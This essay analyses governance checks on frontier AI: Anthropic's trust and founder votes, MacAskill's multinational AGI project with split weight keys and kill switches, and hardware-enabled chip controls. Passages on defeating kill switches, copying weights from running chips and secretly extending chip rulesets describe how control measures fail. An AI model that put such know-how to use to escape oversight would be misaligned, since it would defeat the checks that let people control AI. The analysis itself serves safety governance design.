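A single vacancy could also remove the trust's majority. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the charter then in force, Amodei would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months the shareholder-elected directors could have defeated the trust's directors.

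### How the trustees could stop a release

According to Popular AI, the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Its influence comes mainly from choosing directors. To stop a release that Amodei favoured, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to halt it, or replace them with people who would. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit rule that a decision to release a dangerous model must go to the board.

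The trust has one direct veto. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can block decisions that Anthropic justifies by pointing to its rivals. A company in a race is quite likely to use that excuse, but because the policy can be revised, the veto is weaker than a right written into the charter.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Existing trustees have since elected new ones, and before the listing they consulted Anthropic when doing so. This protects the trust from investors, who have no vote on its members. But if the practice continues, no outside body will be able to replace trustees who have grown too close to the company.

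In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This concern is reasonable because trustees who can't assess a technical safety argument themselves must rely on somebody who can, and the most knowledgeable people often work for Anthropic.

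The trust's power over the board has also weakened another check. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

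### Who could overrule or end the trust

For years, Anthropic published little about how anyone could remove the trust's powers. In the October charter, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. Any other way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was private, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, complained on 22 October that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

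Four days later Anthropic filed its plans. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees may therefore decide the outcome of a serious conflict between the founders and the trust, even though their Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic wanted these shares to provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

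Letting employees vote on whether to remove the trust has some merit. They know more about the models than public shareholders do, and many would notice if the founders were trying to remove the trust for bad reasons. But they work for the company whose managers the trust is supposed to check. Those managers also influence who holds the votes, because they hire and dismiss employees. If AI replaces much of the workforce, a small group of employees chosen by those managers could end up with the deciding votes.

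Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to somebody else. KSL explains that even if the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose. This is a fairly weak substitute for the trust, because a public benefit corporation's directors must balance several interests and so have a lot of room to decide that a profitable release is also good for humanity.

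The trust should become stronger when the founders leave, because their share ends then and the trust's does not. The board would also then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But the founders will probably still be there for the next few years, when AI may advance very quickly.

### Could shareholders around the world provide the check?

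In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model that would involve a broader group of outsiders. Under this model, called open global investment, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies, ideally with stronger corporate governance rules than most countries have now.

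Much of the model's appeal is practical. Companies and stock markets already exist, while a project owned jointly by states would first need those states to agree on terms. Existing investors could keep their shares, so they would have less reason to resist. Foreigners who own part of a leading AI company would also benefit from its success, so their governments might be less tempted to sabotage it.

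Votes would still depend on wealth, so people with no savings would have no say. A defender can answer that people outside the host country would have no say in a national AI project either. But the arrangement combines a share of the profits with a share of control, and a company can offer one without the other.

Anthropic has done almost exactly that. Even if every public investor supported a resolution to stop Anthropic from releasing its next model without the trust's approval, the founders could use their special share to defeat it by 50.1% to at most 49.9%. Anthropic told investors in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. They can do so only if the founders fail to form a majority or the founders' share lapses.

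The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of general votes.

This is true of other companies too. According to data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Anyone who wants open global investment to spread control would probably have to require ordinary voting rights, because founders have little reason to grant them if they can raise money without them.

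It is less obvious that public shareholders with real votes would make AI safer. Investors pressed OpenAI's board to bring Altman back, and Anthropic's structure protects its founders from similar pressure if they want to delay a profitable model. Small investors spread across the world may care more about a catastrophe than about one company's profits, but large funds will cast many of the votes. The case for Bostrom's model is stronger as a way to share the gains from AI than as a veto over dangerous decisions.

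### When staff, investors and founders all want to go ahead

Owners overruled by an outside veto can sometimes restructure the company to escape it. While Unilever owned the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the brand had an independent board to protect its social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that this board's actions backfired, Fortune (2026) reports. The directors tried to stop an Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream in territories under Israeli control. Boycotts followed in July 2021, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. It later spun off its whole ice cream business, so the directors could no longer impose costs on it.

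The Ben & Jerry's directors oversaw a brand, not the parent company. OpenAI's Foundation is better placed because it can remove the company's directors. An AI company might still try to escape oversight by moving its best model to a new business. Anthropic's charter addressed this in October 2026 by requiring the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. That would give the trustees time to object through their directors, if they had a working majority.

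Suppose OpenAI's safety committee halts a model that Altman, the staff and the investors all want to release. None of them can formally outvote the committee, and releasing the model anyway would break an agreement with California. But they could press the committee to change its mind, or press the Foundation's board to replace it, and the agreement might not prevent either. In 2023, OpenAI's directors gave way to this kind of pressure within four days. The veto would probably last long enough to make the dispute public, but whether it lasted much longer might depend on how quickly the attorney general got involved.

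Anthropic's trust looks stronger against investors than against insiders. Its trustees have no financial stake, and public shareholders can't outvote them on the seats they fill. The founders apparently need the employees' help to overrule the trustees, but if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the two groups together can do it within the rules. So the trust's veto wouldn't bind if staff, investors and founders all opposed the trustees. It could still delay a release and force the company to defend its decision in public.

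Both companies could make resistance easier by requiring an outside body's cryptographic signature before they release a major model, with a waiting period for replacement signatories. But a slow or overcautious body could hold back a safe and valuable product, perhaps one that helps people defend themselves against a rival's model.

Competition would remain the best argument against using such a veto. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow AI development on its own, because restraint has to apply across the industry. Trustees who block one company's model can't stop a competitor from releasing something similar a month later. They may then give up the company's income and influence for very little extra safety, and they will hear this argument from people throughout the company.

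## The case for a joint project owned by several states

A veto inside one AI company does not bind its competitors. Supporters of a joint project want several governments to build the most advanced AI together and, in more ambitious versions, to forbid anyone else from building it. No competitor could then release a model that the project had held back, and no single government would control the result.

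The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar give the main argument for multinational ownership in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). By default, the governing board of the project that builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would decide which goals and rules it follows. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, the project could soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. MacAskill and Hadshar think such a project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm every other country without bloodshed. The project would then be a world government in practice, with its voting rules as the constitution. This depends on progress being very fast, sustained and concentrated in one place, and they don't claim to know whether it will be.

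They think a private company is the least likely to end up in that position, because its government can watch it and take it over. A project run by a powerful government has no such overseer. If several governments share control and one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adds that each partner would fear losing power to the others and so insist on checks from the start. He also argues that the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want a dictatorship than one leader picked at random. But that helps only if the median leader decides, rather than the leader of a single state with more than half the votes.

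The obvious alternative to a joint project is for one democracy to build powerful AI first. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States race ahead and then use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, and that China might start a war to prevent it.

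### Laboratories, monopolies and middle powers

Many proposals borrow from CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. Chatham House describes CERN's primary function as providing research equipment that is prohibitively expensive. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* applies the idea to a European AI laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. A board of national representatives would set strategy, and managers would run the laboratory day to day. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada would be founders alongside European Union states. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders, so newcomers couldn't outvote the founders. But companies elsewhere could keep developing AI as before, so the laboratory's members would share control of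 one more AI laboratory, which might not have the most powerful AI.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium of states with a global monopoly on developing advanced AI, housed in one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore. Member states would make cloud companies block any outside training run above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. All members would share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and promises "democratic oversight" of the consortium, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would vote or how many votes a decision would need. This is a serious gap, because anyone who captured MAGIC would face no rival AI project.

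A project led by the United Nations would represent the most people. MacAskill grants that it would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. He still prefers the coalition because he thinks a UN project is less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

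Middle powers have a more immediate worry, that someone else could switch off the AI they depend on. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, concludes from the episode over Anthropic's Fable model that American domestic policy can cut allies off from the best AI without anyone in Washington having considered them. In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that such countries pool their chips, researchers and data. They put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They also projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion, which few middle powers could keep paying alone. They want the project to make decisions quickly, with member states overseeing managers who have considerable freedom, but they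 leave the details to the founders.

Taipei Times (2025) describes an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would give its basic models away. This plan would share access to the models but not control over them, because nobody could cut members off from a model they had already downloaded or veto what anyone did with it.

European countries have now agreed on a smaller project, the European Future AI Lab. It will probably open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion of initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for. The lab may reduce Europe's dependence a little, but it is unlikely to build the world's most powerful AI on that budget. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets middle powers the more realistic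 goal of keeping some choice between American and Chinese AI without trying to match either country in everything.

Other proposals start with the two leading countries, the United States and China. LawAI describes OpenSeek, a laboratory that they would fund together. It would build one base model and tune a separate version for each country, so the two governments would share the model's construction but not necessarily decisions about its use. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its scenario includes an international consortium, but a commenter in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real say in it, because China would object if it could be outvoted.

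### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's proposal of January 2026 is much more specific, so readers can work out who could do what. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong. He wants the US to lead, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies.

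The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could also buy in.

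Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. This limit is a thousand times the one suggested for MAGIC, partly because models grew so much between the two proposals. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it because a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down or pause at the most dangerous moments without losing its lead.

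Votes depend on equity, meaning shares in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Other investors | 23% | Countries only |

To be in good standing, a non-member must not attack members or train large models without permission. These countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. A 15% share of that is $150 billion, which is a large sum for eight countries to spend on a project where they are always in the minority.

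Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

### Who can outvote whom

With 52% of the vote, the United States can win every ordinary vote alone. It can also veto any major decision, because the other members together have only 48%. To pass a major decision, it needs the support of six of the nine founders, including itself, so any four of the other eight can block it.

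If every share carried a vote, the two-thirds requirement would also be a strong check. The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the threshold. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point voted no, the United States would need votes from countries outside the founding group.

However, companies that buy shares cannot vote. If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity carries votes, and the United States' 52% gives it 67.5% of the vote, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Its share of the vote is even larger if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes either. MacAskill's draft treaty suggests this, since it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

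| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | Does the US pass two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 of 100 (52%) | No |
| Countries | No | 52 of 90 (57.8%) | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | Yes |

Companies wouldn't have to buy all 23 points for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes. If the reserved shares vote, 22 points are enough; if they don't, 12 are. And because the project would sell this equity in stages, the United States would probably start above two thirds, before any outside country had bought in. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of *votes* in his summary but 52% of *equity* in his detailed version. Capping its votes at 52% of those cast, whoever buys the remaining equity, would fix the problem.

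Without such a cap, the only check is the required number of founders. The United States could reach that number with its four Five Eyes partners and just one of the chip-making countries. The four chip-making countries have exactly enough members to block a decision, so if one of them supports it, the others need a Five Eyes country to join them.

How well a 6-of-9 rule works depends on the other founders' ability to refuse the United States, their most powerful ally. If each of the other eight has an independent 10% chance of backing whatever an American president wants, the chance that at least five do is about 0.04%. If the four Five Eyes partners always follow the United States, the president needs only one of the remaining four, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The real figure could be higher, since Germany, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection.

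The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal omits the founder count and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. This may be a slip, but amending the treaty is a major decision, so if companies bought the 23%, the United States could rewrite the rules without anyone else's consent.

The major decisions include which company to hire, limits on the rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and how to enforce the agreement. One suggested limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person, which addresses the secret loyalties that Forethought worries about elsewhere.

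But the list omits two important decisions the project can make, which are approving a large training run outside its own data centres and changing the 10²⁷ limit. If both count as ordinary decisions, the United States could let an American company train a bigger model outside the project, though the company would still have to accept oversight to verify that its model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. It is also unclear whether "deploying" a model covers using it inside the project, where it might be designing its own successor. Adding all three decisions to the list would barely slow the project, because none of them comes up every day.

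### What happens if the host seizes the project?

Voting rules matter little if the United States can send soldiers into the data centres and continue the project alone. MacAskill proposes two safeguards against this. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for them.

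The first safeguard could use Shamir's method with a 6-of-9 rule. The founders would probably split the key that decrypts the weights, because it is far smaller than the weights. If American soldiers seized the stored model, they would have an encrypted file and only one of the six pieces needed to decrypt it.

This rule doesn't match the voting rule, though. The United States can veto any major decision, but six of the other eight founders could assemble the key without it and run the model on the half of the compute outside American territory. The US government would probably object if it noticed this. A second layer of encryption, with a key that only the United States held, would give it the same veto over the weights as it has over votes, but the other founders could then no longer continue the project if the United States left.

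The bigger weakness appears when the model runs. Ordinary AI chips need readable weights to do their calculations, so once six founders have agreed to run the model in an American data centre, whoever controls the building may be able to copy the weights, and would then no longer need anyone's piece of the key. Abecassis and colleagues similarly warn that a provider renting out a foreign data centre can exploit its physical access to the machines, and they think this will remain a danger unless hardware security improves a lot. The problem lasts longer during training, when readable weights sit in the chips for weeks or months before there is a finished model to lock away.

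The founders could reduce this risk by dividing the running model between countries, so that the American site does some stages of each calculation and a Japanese or German site does the rest. Neither site would then hold all the weights. The model would run more slowly, because data would constantly have to cross an ocean, and a government in a hurry would press to move the whole model to one site.

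Kill switches are meant for this situation, when the model is already running. If any leader can use one alone, the project has a 1-of-9 rule for stopping. The United States would then find it hard to prevent a shutdown by persuading its allies, and one nervous or bribed government could easily cause one. If each founder independently had a 10% chance of stopping the project without good reason, the chance that at least one did would be about 61%.

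If the switch works by sending a stop command, the host can block the command by cutting the cable first. A better design would shut the machines down unless the founders kept renewing their permission, so cutting the cable would also shut them down. Even then, engineers with physical access and enough time might defeat it. The switches also cover only the project's own data centres. If the United States had copied the weights, it could run them on other American chips, since it had roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute in 2025.

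MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would stop the host from seizing its partners' chips in working order, but the host could keep using the rest.

So the safeguards protect a stored model well but a running one poorly. The other founders' best protection may be their own half of the compute. If they also kept an encrypted copy of the model and six of them stayed united, a host that broke the agreement would face a rival with similar AI, though the host might still win the contest that followed.

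### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill's proposal requires the United States, as the strongest country, to accept limits that it could refuse. In return, it would get shared costs, foreign researchers, first claim on scarce chips and a monopoly that it mostly controls. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would give the middle-power projects a use even if they never build the best model.

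Many of these threats sound far-fetched today, as MacAskill admits, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and could leave them powerless. He also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little. This small concession makes the plan easier to start, but it also means other countries would get much less than an equal say.

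Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that plans for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the failed plans to put atomic energy under international control. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would end the monopoly even if its members behaved well. They think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if the larger plans fail.

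### Slowness, secrecy and concentrated power

A committee of governments may be too slow for a technology that changes every month. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought responds that the United States would run the project day to day and other countries would influence only a few decisions. This mostly answers the objection, but it leaves most decisions to the United States. There would still be some delay in deciding when to deploy a model, though a second opinion is most valuable there. That delay would become dangerous if China stayed outside the project and kept building its own models.

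Adding partners also increases the number of people who could leak or steal the technology. MacAskill lists this as a drawback compared with a purely American project. He chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets, though four of his nine founders are outside that alliance. Splitting the weights also helps, because a spy in one founder's government would get only one piece, which is useless on its own.

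Strict secrecy, however, can leave the other founders without the information they need when they vote on whether a model is safe to deploy. If American officials and contractors decide what they see, they may have only a summary to go on. OpenAI's directors complained of a similar problem in 2023. Giving each founder its own inspectors inside the project would help, but it would also give spies more people to target.

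One of MacAskill's main hesitations is that a single project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Forethought replies that a private AGI would probably obey either the chief executive or the company's largest shareholders, and that the government would step in anyway, hastily setting up its own project without partners. Much of the argument depends on the government stepping in. If that happens regardless, a planned joint project looks better than an improvised national one. Otherwise, competing companies remain a real alternative, and a joint project would remove an existing check.

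MacAskill has become less keen on the idea since writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that better software will speed up AI research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### The people outside the founding group

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a meaningful say. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% of the equity from the reserved shares. It could buy more, but the United States would still have a majority.

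MacAskill and Hadshar also defend weighted votes in principle. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could gain power after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. They would therefore fix each country's share in advance, though they recognise that these shares could become very unfair as populations change.

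They also argue, more surprisingly, that including everyone would add little. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But by the same arithmetic, a democratic project run by the United States alone already gets most of the benefit, so this is a better argument against dictatorship than for any particular coalition. It also leaves out what the excluded people might lose, since a government that answers to 760 million voters has much less reason to protect the other 7 billion people.

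They add that a global democracy might be more authoritarian. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a reason to be cautious about who gets votes, though 31% is high enough to be a concern about the founding countries too.

MacAskill would compensate countries outside the project with a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members won't use it to violate their sovereignty. A permanent arrangement would replace this one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The delay would give people time to design something fairer, perhaps with AI's help. But by then the founders might have superintelligence, and the countries outside would be negotiating without a piece of the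 key or access to a kill switch.

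## The case for joint control of AI chips

MacAskill's joint project would work only if nobody else trained a larger model, so its members would need a way to limit everyone's computing. Joint control of AI chips would provide that limit without a joint project. Countries and companies could keep their own AI systems, while several states jointly decided what the chips running those systems were allowed to do.

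Chips are an attractive point of control because AI developers need so many and so few companies can make them. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call them a natural place to attach promises about AI development. An algorithm can be emailed and a model's weights can be carried out of a building, but a data centre with 100,000 chips needs land, electricity and suppliers. No country makes the most advanced chips alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the states that produce the newest chips could together require every one to have features such as multiparty control.

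A rule built into a chip could also outlast the government that agreed to it. A state can quickly stop obeying an ordinary treaty, but its chips would keep applying the old rules until the other signatories helped change them. Countries without a leading AI company would then have a lasting say over how others use the technology, which a promise from a stronger state can't give them.

### How flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would work

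The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on an idea by David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. The first is a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. The second is a sealed enclosure around the chip and this processor. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a mechanism wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again.

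Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless it passes a safety test. A company starts a training run on 50,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and signs the count with a key that never leaves the enclosure. The processors exchange these counts over encrypted links and add them up. If the total stays below the limit, they can issue a signed statement confirming this without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. If the total reaches the limit and there is no record of a passed test, they stop the run.

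This would ease an old problem in arms control, where inspectors who can confirm that a rival is complying usually learn its secrets too. But every state would have to trust the guarantee processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that experts from all sides review an open design. If that isn't enough, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. Inspectors would also test about one in a thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one, rising to 95% for 3,000.

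The proposal depends on hardware that can resist tampering by a government's engineers, but the security features of current AI chips probably can't, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

States could use flexHEGs only to report what their chips have done. A chip's owner could still break a rule or decline to report, and the other states would respond in some other way, perhaps by abandoning the rule themselves. For reporting, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could block forbidden work. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip before an attacker got past the processor, because an owner who had decided to break the rules openly wouldn't care about leaving traces.

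Chips that block forbidden work would make an agreement harder to cheat on and slower to leave. Under a reporting agreement, a government that wants to cheat can claim that some chips were lost and send them to a secret data centre. If those chips carried an enforced ruleset, they would still block the training of a forbidden model there. A state that wants to leave would first have to build up a stock of unrestricted chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one obsolete for frontier work. The other states would probably notice the build-up and have time to react.

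The disadvantage is that chips can enforce only rules about things the guarantee processor can detect. Searching a bank's software for flaws involves the same computation whether the person running the search wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect chips to enforce a few prohibitions and states to report on everything that is harder to define.

The two uses also distribute power differently. An enforced ruleset gives a great deal of power to whoever can change it, while reporting gives no state a new way to interfere with another's chips.

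### Who has to sign a change

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs serve as approvers. Manufacturers install the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor, which accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. No approver can impose rules that would cripple another's AI industry, because each one has a veto.

But new restrictions also need every approver's signature, so the approver least worried about the risk effectively decides how cautious everyone is. It can also refuse to sign an urgent safety fix until the others give it something unrelated, such as a trade concession. Adding approvers makes both problems worse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's key, though they would then need their own rule for when to use it.

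The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, perhaps with more votes for larger states and some votes for big companies. A single holdout could no longer block a fix, but a large enough majority could act against one member. It might pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one country, or keep that country's chips restricted until it shared its technology.

A state that wants protection from this needs enough votes to block a change. If there are n votes and a change needs k of them, blocking it takes n−k+1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, which is one too few. For example, if there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state needs four votes to block it. A state with three would have no veto, because the others could pass the change with their seven votes if they united.

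Powerful states will probably each insist on enough votes to block decisions, which would make a voting system work much like requiring approval from each of them. Neither system does much to protect people whose governments have no key. If the approvers were the United States, China and the European Union, requiring unanimity would protect each of them from the other two, but India would have no protection if all three agreed.

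### Updates that expire

If owners could decline updates, anyone who disliked a new restriction could keep using the old rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore make each update expire after a set period, for example three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner hasn't installed a new update by then, the device locks. The earliest versions might last only a month, so engineers could fix mistakes quickly.

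An approver's veto is much more dangerous when the rules expire. If new rules need every signature and the old ones are about to lapse, a single approver can threaten to shut down all the AI chips in the system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group extend the current rules while the dispute continues.

That allows a different kind of cheating. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter ruleset after a frightening discovery, but one approver then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset, installs it in a few of its own data centres and carries on as before. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

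The number of signatures needed for an extension decides which danger is greater. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to keep old rules in secret | Approvers needed to force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of the three approvers to agree looks like the best compromise, though two could then threaten the third with a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome such a threat if the two used it to demand more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

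Other precautions would help a little. Chips could report which ruleset they are running, but a government could claim that chips it had moved to a secret site were lost in transit. The approvers could keep their keys inside devices that number every signature and block the signing of two rulesets for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. These devices seem worth pursuing because they would prevent secret extensions without making a lockdown any easier.

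### A baseline ruleset as a bill of rights

An expired device could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights and suggest two permanent permissions. Small clusters of chips with slow connections to the outside could run anything, and any chip could run work that particular authorities had once approved, such as using a model they had found safe.

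With a baseline, the approvers couldn't censor small models everywhere or switch off a hospital's approved AI by letting an update lapse. The baseline would also make majority voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could ignore the new rules and use only what the baseline allows. But a major state probably wouldn't tolerate that for long, because it would be giving up frontier research while the others continued.

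Permanent permissions can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be mistakes, for example if a model that passed its tests is later found to help people make biological weapons. Better algorithms will also let small clusters do work that once took large ones, so a cluster size that was harmless when the chips were made may be dangerous five years later. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into the first flexHEGs, so early agreements might have to do without one.

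An even stronger protection would be a ratchet that allows rules to become looser but never stricter. It would stop approvers from adding abusive rules later, but also from responding to a new danger unless they had made the first ruleset very strict.

### When one state escapes and vetoes the repair

The worst case combines a technical failure with the veto. Engineers in one of three approver states find a software flaw that lets them turn off the rules on their own chips. Their government keeps the flaw secret and begins training forbidden models. When the other two states find out, they want to lift the limits on their own chips to catch up, but that requires a new ruleset, which the cheating state won't sign.

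The other two states can extend the current rules and remain bound by them, or let the rules expire and lose the use of their chips. If extensions also need every signature, the cheating state can force this lockdown by not signing. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility that the rules would bind the other two states but not the cheater could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to important states.

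Dropping unanimity would help, because four out of five approvers could overrule a fifth who cheated, but they could also act together against an honest one. A more targeted change would be to require every signature to tighten the rules but only a majority to loosen them. The victims of cheating could then unlock their chips, but a majority could also end the agreement whenever it wanted to race.

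A third possibility is to let each state release its own chips from joint control after giving public notice and waiting, say, 30 days. The other states couldn't stop it, but they would have warning. However, if one state cheated, it would keep its head start for another month while the others waited, on top of however long the cheating had gone unnoticed.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting agreements are probably more stable than enforced ones, if reporting is enough to address the danger. Under a reporting agreement, a state that catches a rival cheating can respond the same day because its own chips are unrestricted. But every other state also has a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start a very fast race.

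States could also threaten to switch off one another's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renews a signed licence. If five states issue the licences, any one of them can disable a chip that needs all five licences, but all five must agree to disable a chip that needs only one.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the central proposal of its *AI 2040* scenario, relies on threats of this kind. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would each hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or build their data centres in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The second option seems more reliable, because a state that had hacked its chips might have removed the kill switch too.

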